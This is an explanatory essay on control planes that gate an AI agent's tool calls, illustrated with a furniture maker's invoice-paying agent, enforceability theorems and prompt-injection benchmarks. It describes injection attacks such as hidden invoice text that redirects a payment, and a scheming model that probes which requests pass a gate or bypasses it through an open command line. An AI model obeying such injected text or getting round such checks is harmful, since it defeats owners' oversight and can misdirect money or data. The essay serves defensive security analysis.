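# How far a control plane can constrain an AI agent whose actions are chosen by an unreliable model

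## What does a control plane do between an AI agent and the world?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through which it can act, such as an email account, a payment system, a file store or a command line. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to pick out the requests in that text and carry them out. A control plane is software between the model and its tools that decides which requested actions may run and records its decisions. Fifty years ago, security engineers were asking how much safety such a layer could give on computers shared by human users. The same question now applies to models, which may be mistaken, deceived or pursuing the wrong ends.

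The agent makes its request as a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a structured call, the host program executes the call, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next call. Looking something up and sending money are both tool calls. One call can involve several parties: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the passwords, and the service that receives the request. When a clerk logs in to a bank's website, the clerk asks, chooses and holds the password. With an agent, these roles are divided, so somebody has to decide whose authority each action carries.

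The term "control plane" comes from computer networking. A network's forwarding plane moves packets of data. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines the control plane as the part that decides how devices should forward those packets and sends the decisions to the devices. Vendors have since applied the term to AI agents. Microsoft (2026) markets Agent 365, which it put on general release in May, as a control plane to "observe, govern, and secure agents". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had released something narrower in March. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it before letting it through. The analogy with networks is a bit loose, because a network's control plane can set up forwarding tables in advance and let the packets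 flow, whereas an agent's control plane has to rule on each action as it comes. The gate is the place where it does so, and the policy is the set of written rules that the gate applies.

### Propose, decide, execute

Suppose a small furniture maker gives an agent the job of paying invoices and answering suppliers' email. The agent can read the inbox, send email and pay suppliers. The finance manager has written a short policy:

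- The agent may pay any supplier on the approved list up to £2,000 at a time, into the bank account on file.
- Larger payments to those suppliers go to the finance manager for review.
- The agent may email colleagues and approved suppliers.
- Nothing else runs.

An invoice for £1,840 arrives from Harlow Timber, which is on the list. The model reads it and proposes a payment, which reaches the gate as a payload:

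```
tool:     pay_supplier
payee:    Harlow Timber
amount:   1840.00 GBP
invoice:  2217
purpose:  "March timber delivery, due Friday"
```

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) divides each action into three phases. In the *propose* phase, the model fills in a structured form, choosing from a finite set of action types that the deployer has defined. It never writes a raw command to the bank. In the *decide* phase, a policy checker that contains no language model checks the form and its context (whose session this is, what labels the data carries) and allows or denies the action. In the *execute* phase, a small trusted program called an adapter turns an allowed form into the real call.

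Most of the design work goes into how the gate decides, and much of that concerns which facts it can rely on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that grants bulk discounts to platinum customers ordering at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model, so the rule can only restrict it to permitted values. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a monitor against leaks through tool calls gives no weight to the model's prose, retrieved documents, or any claim of authority in the proposed arguments. On that approach, the "purpose" line in the Harlow payload has no bearing on the decision, which depends on the approved list and the limit. The gate handles only the payload. The adapter then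 looks up Harlow's account number, and the effect occurs when £1,840 leaves the bank.

A second design, in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), lets the gate defer an action as well as permit or deny it. A deferred action waits, typically for a person's decision. Approval changes the recorded state, and the gate then evaluates the action again, so approval alone doesn't release it. If Harlow sends a bill for £3,400 and somebody removes Harlow from the list before the manager decides, the gate denies the payment even if the manager then approves it.

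Fatmi also puts a translation step before the decision, since models phrase the same request in many ways. In a worked trace, this step reduces three versions of one email request, which differ in the order of their fields and in some irrelevant extras, to identical bytes. The gate computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of those bytes and ties its permit to the hash, so a permit for one email can't be used for another. If the gate crashes, times out or cannot find its policy, nothing runs. In the vendor's own benchmark on a single developer workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, while a language model usually needs seconds to reply.

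### The reference monitor

The underlying idea is much older than agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel that had looked into it. The panel's worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run arbitrary programs. Its proposal was a reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. (Later accounts often list "impossible to bypass" as a fourth, though it is hard to see how a monitor could be always invoked and also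 bypassable.)

Each requirement applies to the furniture maker's payment gate. If the agent also has a command line from which it can reach the bank's website, it can bypass the gate on the payment tool. AWS promises enforcement only for tool traffic "routed through the Gateway", so the customer must ensure that no other traffic exists. If the agent can edit the file that holds the approved list, the gate will enforce whatever list the agent writes.

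Anderson used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, as a warning about size. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this check was switched off whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which nobody could do. A language model inside the gate would be far harder still to verify, which is probably the best reason to keep one out. *Agenra* (2026) instead builds its gate around a core written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so that the functions making the decision have proofs attached.

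Proof matters here because testing is weak evidence. Anderson observed that when a team of hired attackers fails to break a system, its security is still unknown, though at the time no such team had failed. The same caution applies to Fatmi's tests, in which 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did 10,000 more through a different software library. The paper also reports "coverage" of 0.9993 for normal operation, defining coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit. Read literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected on purpose, which may well be right, but the "always invoked" requirement allows no exceptions.

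In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that agent gates now copy almost entirely. One is to refuse any action the policy doesn't explicitly allow. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to detect. For example, if the finance manager forgets to list an approved supplier, a payment fails and somebody complains the same day. If the policy instead listed forbidden payees, a forgotten entry would let money out, quite possibly without anyone noticing. AWS's gateway follows this principle by blocking everything until a policy allows it.

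Another of their principles is least privilege, meaning that every program should run with only the powers its job needs. The invoice agent should therefore not have a command line or a tool for adding suppliers. Default deny blocks actions the policy's author forgot to consider, and least privilege limits the damage when the gate allows an action it should have blocked.

Least privilege also explains why the model must hold no credentials. Suppose the bank's access key sits in the model's context, or in a file the agent can read. If the agent has any route to the internet, it can then call the bank directly without sending the gate a payload. The model could also leak a key in its context by including it in an email. To prevent this, the control plane can keep the key and use it only after a permit, or, as Fatmi describes, issue a narrow credential that covers only the approved action. Fatmi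 puts this in implementation notes that a conforming system may ignore, and assumes elsewhere that the tools obey the gate. This priority looks backwards, because a bank that accepts any request with the right key will do so whether or not the gate approved it. The gate's decision is binding mainly because the control plane keeps the key.

### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state what the arrangement buys as a theorem about their gate, which they call the Command Gate. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the finite set of action types that the deployer has defined, and let $\sigma$ be the authorization function, which takes an action $a$, its parameters and the context and returns allow or deny. Assume a correct implementation of $\sigma$, meaning one that is deterministic, mediates every action and contains no language model. Then no sequence of model outputs can bring about the execution of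 an action outside $\mathcal{A}$, or of an action for which

$$\sigma(a, \mathit{params}, \mathit{ctx}) = \text{deny}.$$

The claim that a denied action never runs is given without a proof, and it barely needs one. If a denied payment did run, $\sigma$ must have returned allow for it, because every action passes through $\sigma$ first and nothing runs without an allow. But $\sigma$ is a fixed function that returns deny for this payload in this context, so the payment cannot have run.

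Nearly all of the theorem's content is therefore in its assumptions. Its guarantee covers *every* sequence of model outputs and doesn't depend on an attack rate or on the model's character, but it holds only under several conditions that are hard to check. Complete mediation is a property of the whole deployment, so a command line that somebody left enabled can break it. The context must be true and must come from somewhere the model cannot write. The adapter must do what the payload describes. Determinism only makes decisions repeatable, so a gate with a bad rule will make the same bad decision every time.

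Bhattarai and Vu's example shows how much the gate depends on context. Hidden text in a PDF tells a research assistant to email out a private login key. The model proposes the email, and the gate denies it because the body carries a "confidential" label. Some component had to attach that label when the agent read the file and carry it into the draft. *The Claws in Plain Sight* acknowledges that its own tracking fails when the model paraphrases. Bhattarai and Vu's position paper proposes targets, including zero forbidden calls on injection benchmarks and under 5% false blocks, but reports no measurements against them.

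Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only what Bhattarai and Vu call authorization security, meaning that no forbidden action runs. They distinguish this from overall safety, where no harm results, even from permitted actions. For example, the furniture maker's agent may email approved suppliers, so a gate that applies the manager's four rules will let it send Harlow Timber a list of what the firm pays Harlow's competitors.

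*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests an external monitor with an agent that manages files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope disappeared in 1,350 sandbox trials. The paper treats these perfect scores as evidence of correctness, not robustness, because the checks are deterministic and the trials only confirm that the code works. Deletions inside the permitted scope still went through in 31 of 42 "deputy" trials, named after the problem of an intermediary misusing authority it legitimately holds. These deletions were not a malfunction, because the policy allowed them.

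### Error, injection and wrong aims

A model can be unreliable in at least three ways, which call for quite different remedies if one is trying to fix the model.

The most obvious risk is that the model makes an honest mistake, such as misreading £1,840 as £18,400 or paying an invoice that doesn't exist. The first reason AWS lists for distrusting the model is that it can "hallucinate harmful actions with complete confidence".

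In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the agent reads, and the text redirects what the agent does. An invoice might include a line in white type on a white page, invisible to the manager, that instructs the assistant to pay a firm called Mercer Holdings instead. This can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's invoice as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Any marker showing who wrote which part is also made of tokens, and an attacker can type those too. Bhattarai and Vu conclude from this that no amount of training can make the separation between instructions and other text unforgeable. Their proof is a sketch, and it relies on the assertion that any rule based on content has some input that fools it. They claim only that an attack's chance of success is above zero, which is compatible with a model that is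 almost never fooled.

The designs check where a value came from. *ToolFence* (2026), which uses the example of a payment involving an untrusted payee named Mallory, lets a policy require that an argument appear in the actual output of a named source tool during the current session. If that tool has not run, the call fails.

Third, the model may understand the task and the policy but pursue a different aim. The closest precedent is Anderson's malicious user, an insider with a valid account and the skill to write programs that attack the system. *Agenra* adopts the same standard and aims to block calls that violate the policy "even when the agent deliberately proposes them".

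The gate can refuse a forbidden action without determining why the model chose it. A denied payment of £18,400 to Mercer Holdings may come from a mistake, a prompt injection or the model's own scheme, but the payload is the same in each case, and so the gate refuses it in the same way. The approach is attractive because nobody has to detect the injection or work out the model's motives first. Bhattarai and Vu go further and call alignment (what the model tries to do) and authorization (what it may do) orthogonal concerns.

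That seems right for denied actions but too strong for permitted ones, where the three causes differ. A mistaken model's errors fall inside the permitted region more or less by accident, because it is not looking for a gap in the policy. An attacker who writes an injection is looking for one, but from outside, and may have to guess at the rules. A capable model with wrong aims can observe which requests go through and choose those that best serve its purpose. The gate limits which actions are possible, but the model still chooses among them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

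Even a gate that met every requirement above and enforced every "safety property" (a rule whose breach is evident at a definite moment) could let harm through in three ways. The gate checks the payload, so an action can pass if its description leaves out what it will really do. Actions that are each permissible can also add up to a result the policy was meant to prevent, which Surapani and colleagues count among the main unsolved problems in the field. Finally, the policy itself can be wrong, and the gate will then enforce the mistake.

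## Which rules can a gate enforce whatever the model proposes?

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem guarantees that an action which the gate denies never runs. It assumes that somebody has already written a function that returns "deny" at the right moments, and for some rules nobody can. Suppose the furniture maker's finance manager adds three rules to the invoice agent's policy:

- The agent pays no supplier more than £5,000 in a day.
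- Once the manager revokes the agent's access to email, the agent sends nothing further.
- After every payment, the agent eventually sends the supplier a confirmation.

A gate can enforce the daily cap and the revocation rule against any model, however capable or hostile. It cannot enforce the confirmation rule, even with more memory or computing power.

### Bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions that an agent carries out in one run, and a prefix is the beginning of a trace up to some point. Say the agent pays Harlow Timber £1,840 in the morning, £1,900 at noon and £1,500 in the afternoon. The day's total is then £5,240, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach. Those three payments are a bad prefix, meaning a beginning that breaks the rule however the run continues. A safety property is a rule whose every violation contains a bad prefix. If $P$ is the set of traces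 that the rule permits, and $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of a trace $x$, then $P$ is a safety property when

$$x \notin P \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{there is an } n \text{ such that } x_{\le n}\,y \notin P \text{ for every continuation } y.$$

The word "safety" is a technical term here. A ban on sending email on Tuesdays is a safety property, though it protects nobody.

The confirmation rule has no bad prefixes. If the agent paid Harlow a month ago and has sent no confirmation, it can still comply by sending one. Only a trace in which the confirmation never comes breaks the rule, and there is no particular moment in that trace when the breach happens. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

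Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a single run, and can stop it, can enforce only safety properties. Because the monitor has access to only one run, the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself. This excludes relational properties, which require comparing runs. The monitor also has no access to future steps, so it cannot let a run pass through a forbidden state on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the run might end there. Finally, whenever it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, because every violation appears within some finite beginning of the run and no later step can undo it.

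In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send one. Two such monitors in a row enforce both of their rules, so the finance manager can add rules one at a time.

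### Monitors that hold actions back

Schneider's monitor can only stop the program, but real monitors often do more. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described a monitor, the edit automaton, that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of its own. That analysis covered only programs that eventually finish. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended it to programs that may run forever, and proved that an edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

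The monitor does so by holding back the agent's request to pay Harlow while reporting that the payment succeeded. If the agent later issues the confirmation, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation together. If the agent never issues it, the payment is never made. No unconfirmed payment therefore goes out, and everything requested by an agent that obeys the rule eventually goes through.

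Ligatti and colleagues call the rules this method can enforce "infinite renewal properties". An infinite trace satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely empty its buffer. Every safety property is a renewal property. If all of a system's runs end, the method can enforce any rule that a computer can check and that doing nothing would satisfy, because the monitor can hold actions back until releasing them would satisfy the rule.

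Small changes in wording matter, though. The method works for the confirmation rule if one confirmation covers all earlier payments. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own, and the agent pays invoice 1, pays invoice 2, confirms 1, pays 3, confirms 2, pays 4, confirms 3 and so on. Every payment gets its confirmation, but from the first payment onwards at least one is always outstanding. A monitor that must release actions in their original order never finds a moment to do it. Ligatti and colleagues give this pattern for programs that open and close resources. (A monitor with permission to reorder could hold each payment until its own confirmation arrived, and a bookkeeper might well not mind.)

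The more serious limitation is that pretending works only while nothing outside the monitor needs the action to have happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. If the confirmation rule required *Harlow* to confirm receipt, a monitor that held back the money until then would wait forever. Agents probably run into this sooner than most programs, because so much of their work is asking somebody something and acting on the answer. Holding back actions suits a coding agent better, since it can edit a private copy of the files until someone accepts the whole set of changes.

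### Ray's theorem

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules a gate can still enforce when it has no buffer and cannot undo actions. Before each proposed action takes effect, the gate must allow it, block it or substitute another. Its decision can depend on the proposal, the actions that have already taken effect, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that the theorem assumes are always correct. That assumption is reasonable for a fact such as "this payee is on the approved list", but much less so for "this email contains personal data", which only a fallible judge could determine.

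The gate has to be both *sound* and *transparent*. It is sound if the actions that take effect always comply with the policy, whatever the model proposes. It is transparent if, whenever all the model's proposals comply, it lets each one through unaltered as it comes. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound for the three rules above and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

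Ray's Theorem 1 concerns policies that permit at least one trace. It states that a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy $P$ exactly when

$$P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

Here $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of good prefixes, those that do not contain a bad prefix. $\mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the class of policies whose good prefixes can be recognised by a machine with finitely many states, a fixed number of registers that can each store a piece of data such as a name, and separate counters for each supplier or other key. $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the tests the machine can make on data, and $\Pi$ for the facts it receives from outside. If the gate can be any program, the second condition is instead that some program can decide whether a prefix is good.

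That condition excludes some rules. "Never run a script that would delete the ledger" has clear bad prefixes, but no program can determine for every script whether it would delete the ledger.

The conditions are sufficient because the gate can run the recognising machine alongside the agent. For each proposed action, the gate checks which state the machine would enter next. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the machine where it was, since a blocked action has no effect. Otherwise, it allows the action and advances the machine. The gate is sound because the effects never form a bad prefix, and a safety property cannot be violated without one. It is also transparent, because a compliant trace has only good prefixes, so the gate blocks none of its actions.

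The proof in the other direction supposes that some gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is *not* a safety property. Then some forbidden trace $x$ has no bad prefix, so every prefix of $x$ is also a prefix of some permitted trace. If the model proposes $x$ one action at a time, the history and the proposed action at each step are the same as on some permitted trace. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action on that permitted trace, and a deterministic gate must then allow it on $x$ too. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, which the policy forbids, and this contradicts the assumption that the gate is sound.

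The printed proof has an error at the end of this argument. It derives its contradiction from a bad prefix of $x$, but $x$ has none by assumption, and Ray's formal definition of soundness requires only that no bad prefix occur. The theorem holds if soundness instead requires the completed trace to comply with the policy, as Ligatti and colleagues define it.

The remaining step shows that an enforceable policy must also have recognisable good prefixes. We can test any finite sequence of actions by feeding it to the gate and rejecting it at the first action the gate does not allow. Every good prefix passes because the gate is transparent, and every bad one fails because the gate is sound, so the gate itself recognises good prefixes. Ray also shows that neither deciding randomly nor substituting actions lets a gate enforce more policies, though a substitute action may be less of a nuisance than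 a block.

### The three rules at the gate

For the daily cap, the gate keeps a counter for each supplier and each day. The counter starts at zero, and the gate allows a payment only if the amount already paid plus the new amount is at most £5,000. Here is how one day with Harlow might go:

| Proposed payment | Already paid that day | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £1,840 | £0 | allow |
| £1,900 | £1,840 | allow |
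| £1,500 | £3,740 | block |
| £1,200 | £3,740 | allow |

The blocked payment leaves the counter at £3,740 because no money moved, and the last payment brings it to £4,940. All four amounts are below the manager's £2,000 limit for a single payment, so a gate without a memory would have allowed £6,440. The model can propose these payments in any order, with any explanation, and the total stays under the cap. The date has to come from a trusted clock, as Ray specifies for a similar rule, because otherwise the model could date a payment tomorrow and start a new counter.

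The revocation rule needs only one bit of memory, which changes when the manager revokes access. After that, the gate blocks every attempt to send. The rule has the same form as Schneider's rule about reading files, and the same practical difficulty. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule holds only if its definition of "send" includes them all. For example, a calendar tool that emails invitations to guests would have to count as sending.

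The confirmation rule fails at the first payment, as Ray shows with a nearly identical example. An honest agent would pay and then confirm, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. But a different agent could make the same payment and then do nothing. The gate cannot recall the money, and it has no further proposal to refuse. Substituting another action for the payment does not help, because an equivalent action leaves the same problem and any other action prevents the honest agent from making a valid payment.

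The manager can still write similar rules that are safety properties. One is that the agent may not make a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The gate can enforce this rule, which allows at most one unconfirmed payment, but it can't ensure that the last payment is confirmed. Schneider describes a rule for online sellers with the same gap. Once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service, but it may also stop without providing it. The manager could instead forbid any payment that the agent hasn't already announced to the supplier. The gate can enforce that too, but the agent may then announce payments that it never makes.

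### What the gate can only watch

Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but still no gate can enforce it. "The agent confirms every payment within 24 hours" has bad prefixes, since a payment followed by 24 hours without a confirmation breaks the rule for good. But the passing of time completes the violation, and the gate cannot block that. Schneider had noticed the same problem with a rule limiting how many seconds anyone may wait for a shared resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it takes too many.

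*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can see but not prevent. (Ramadge and Wonham made a similar division in control engineering in 1987, between events that a supervisor can disable and events that it cannot.) Under this theory, a rule is enforceable only if every sequence of actions that violates it includes a controllable action after which no continuation could satisfy the rule. The monitor must also be able to compute its decisions.

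Basin and colleagues compare two similar rules. The first forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can block the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure or make time pass faster. The second requires a system to deliver within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it can neither make the system deliver nor stop time from passing.

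Ray's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because it assumes that the gate can block every action in the trace. For the invoice agent, the gate can block only the actions the agent proposes. It may be able to observe the clock, the arrival of email and the manager's revocation of access, but it cannot stop them. The gate can still enforce the revocation rule, because only an attempt to send would break it, and the gate controls sending.

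Suppose the manager wants the firm's bank account never to be overdrawn. The gate might allow a payment of £1,840 that leaves £600 in the account, and the next morning the bank might collect a £900 direct debit for rent, which the gate has no chance to refuse. The manager could instead require every payment to leave at least £3,000, a stricter rule that the gate can enforce. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the one it implies, but may also stop runs that nobody objected to. Here, the gate would sometimes refuse a payment that the firm could have afforded. The reserve also protects the account only if the other withdrawals stay within it, which the gate cannot ensure.

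A gate can therefore block a request, but it can't control the consequences of one it allows, such as what Harlow does with the contents of an email. It also can't make the agent take an action that the agent omits. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) separates the power to block an action from the power to add one, and lists sending an email among the actions that a monitor can block but not add.

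The control plane can work around this for simple duties because it holds credentials that a monitor would usually lack. The adapter that pays Harlow could itself send a standard message saying that the firm has paid £1,840 for invoice 2217. Ordinary code would then send the confirmation, so the model could not omit it. But this only works for duties that someone can specify in advance. If the manager expects the agent to report invoices that look forged, the adapter has no standard message to send, because the model must first judge whether an invoice looks forged. If the model detects a forgery but doesn't report it, there is no proposed action for the gate to refuse.

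The remaining option is to detect the omission afterwards. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes enforcement, which prevents a violation, from verification, which only reports it. A recent system, *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does both by checking each proposed call against the record of the run so far. One of its rules, for software that processes video from a car's camera, requires the agent to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before another component uses it. If the agent skips the validation, VIGIL blocks the later step. When a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL gives its verdict only at the end of the run.

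On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. These are good results but not a guarantee. The logical check is exact for the policy and the record it receives, so the errors presumably arise earlier, when software translates English rules and a messy log of tool calls into logic.

### Results against prompt injection

Rules against paying unapproved payees or emailing strangers are safety properties. Prompt injections typically aim to cause such actions, so a gate ought to do well against them. The usual test is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with injected instructions. It measures attack success (the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met) and utility under attack (the share in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects).

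*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate in front of the agent's tools that blocks every call no rule allows. Because the right permissions depend on the task, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes permissions for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which might lead the rule-writing model to propose a permission for that too.

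An ordinary program, not a model, decides whether each proposed rule change needs approval. It uses a solver to compare the calls that the old and new rules allow. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. Changes that add any need explicit approval from a person or program that can refuse. A change that swaps one permission for another must also count as an addition, or an attacker could trade a harmless permission for a dangerous one. No new action can therefore become allowed without approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of the changes needed approval.

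On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before on both. The remaining 1.0% doesn't contradict Ray's theorem, since AgentDojo counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's goal is met, even if the policy permitted every step. The theorem covers only what the policy forbids, and in Progent a fallible model drafts the policy.

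Later evidence fits this explanation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares Progent and a rival gate on the same model, this time using hand-written policies for Progent. No attack succeeded against either gate. With Progent, utility under attack was 59.7% on the banking tasks and 88.5% on the office tasks. With the rival gate, it was 58.8% and 86.7%. The model had changed as well as the policies, so better policies may not explain the improvement.

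CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) relies on more than a gate. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, one model reads the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts values from the untrusted material. For the furniture maker, the program might fetch the week's invoices, extract the payee and amount from each, and pay them. White text in an invoice could not add a step, but it might still get the second model to return Mercer Holdings as the payee. CaMeL therefore runs the program on an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

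According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also rates its security well above that of several other defences, but mentions a "comparatively modest utility cost". Some loss of utility seems hard to avoid, because a plan fixed before anyone opens the email cannot cover a task like Alice's, where the email contains the instructions. CaMeL's results are weaker evidence for gates alone, since it changes what the planning model reads as well as checking what the agent does.

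A guarantee that is meant to hold whatever the model proposes should be tested without the model. *Bounded Agents* includes such a test, in which the attacker's tool calls go straight into the run as if the model had complied fully. Some of these attacks fail even with no gate, because AgentDojo checks the final state of its simulated world and some calls run before the data they need is available. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses a script to simulate an attacker in full control of the agent. The script runs in a compartment of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, and the compartment has channels only to the functions that the task needs. The script therefore can't send email during a task that only involves reading files. But if the task is to pay an invoice, the compartment needs a channel to the payment function, and a further check has to stop the script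 from paying Mercer Holdings.

The ordinary benchmark has become less informative about gates with newer models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests two current models on 20 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking set, using one standard form of injection. No attack succeeded against either model even without a gate, so a gate could not improve the score. A more inventive attacker might do better. The models still issued seven calls that served the attacker, and the gate blocked them.

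The gate also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered task success without attacks from 100% to 80% on both models. That figure is rough, because one payment can account for 20 points only if there were about five separate tasks. But the problem is general, because a list can't be used to distinguish a new supplier from Mercer Holdings if it contains neither. A firm that takes on a supplier every week will have a payment blocked every week until somebody adds the name.

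## Does the gate see what an action will do, or only how it is described?

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can identify the action it is checking. In practice the gate reads a payload, while the policy is about effects. The finance manager cares whether money leaves the firm's account and who gets it, not whether the payload says `pay_supplier`. For the Harlow payment, the difference between payload and effect is small, because the form names a payee and an amount, and ordinary code turns them into a transfer.

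The gap between how an action is described and what it will do can be large in four situations. The payload may be a program, whose text doesn't determine what will happen when it runs. Whether the policy allows the action may depend on a fact in a record that the payload doesn't mention. Conditions may change after the gate checks them. Or the gate may rely on fields that the agent fills in about itself, such as its purpose or confidence.

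### Payloads that are programs

Suppose the agent also gets a command line, for tidying up the accounts folder, and the manager forbids any script that would delete the ledger. The gate receives the script's text and has to predict what the script will do. No program can do this correctly for every script, and the proof is short. Imagine that somebody has written a checker that can. Take any program $P$ that only calculates and touches no files, and give the checker this script:

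```
run P until it finishes
delete the ledger
```

The script deletes the ledger if and only if $P$ finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every $P$, so the checker cannot exist.

Nothing in the argument depends on ledgers. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers every question about what programs compute. Write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes, and let $S$ be any set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Then no program can decide, for every $e$, whether

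$$\varphi_e \in S.$$

A checker can answer questions about a script's text, such as whether the word "delete" appears in it, but it cannot always answer questions about the script's behaviour, unless the answer is the same for every program.

The theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program, and most scripts are not hard cases. A one-line command that copies a file nearly always does what it appears to do. A checker can also return "unknown" for scripts it can't decide, and the gate can refuse those. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but in general the only way to exploit that is to run the program and see what it does. With an agent, however, the model writes the script, and a model with wrong aims, or an attacker steering the model, can choose a hard case.

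One response is to restrict the language, as Bhattarai and Vu do by making the model fill in a form from a fixed menu instead of writing raw commands. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a short menu whose items somebody already understands. But the tool behind each item is also a program, and somebody has to describe it correctly.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools. The tools came from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents find and call tools. For a tool $T$, let $\Phi$ stand for what it does and $\Psi$ for its side effects, each either as the description claims or as the code actually has it. The description is inconsistent with the code when

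$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}).$$

The paper's example is a weather lookup that also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The paper reports inconsistencies between description and behavior in 9.93% of the tools. That figure probably overstates the danger for a gate, because the most common fault was a tool that did less than its description promised, and because a language model made the comparisons. Still, a manager who permits a "weather lookup" for every agent may unknowingly permit a small data leak.

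Another response is to over-approximate, which means treating the code as if it did everything it might do. If the gate can't determine whether a script copies the ledger into an email, it treats the script as if it does. The gate's only errors are then false blocks, and the crudest version blocks every script.

Instead of predicting what a program will do, the gate can let it run to the end on a copy of the ledger and observe the result. Rice's theorem concerns what a program would do, so it doesn't rule out observing what a finished run did. Without the copy, the ledger would be gone by the time the gate saw the result.

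### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines trial runs on a copy with over-approximation to monitor agents that have a command line. The system came from Google DeepMind and three other institutions in November 2026. Its introductory example involves three commands and two company files. The agent may upload a harmless status report to an outside website, but a sensitive inventory file must not leave the company's machines.

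| Step | What the command does | The report's label beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uploads the report | public | allow |
| 2 | copies the inventory over the report | public | allow |
| 3 | uploads the report | sensitive | deny |

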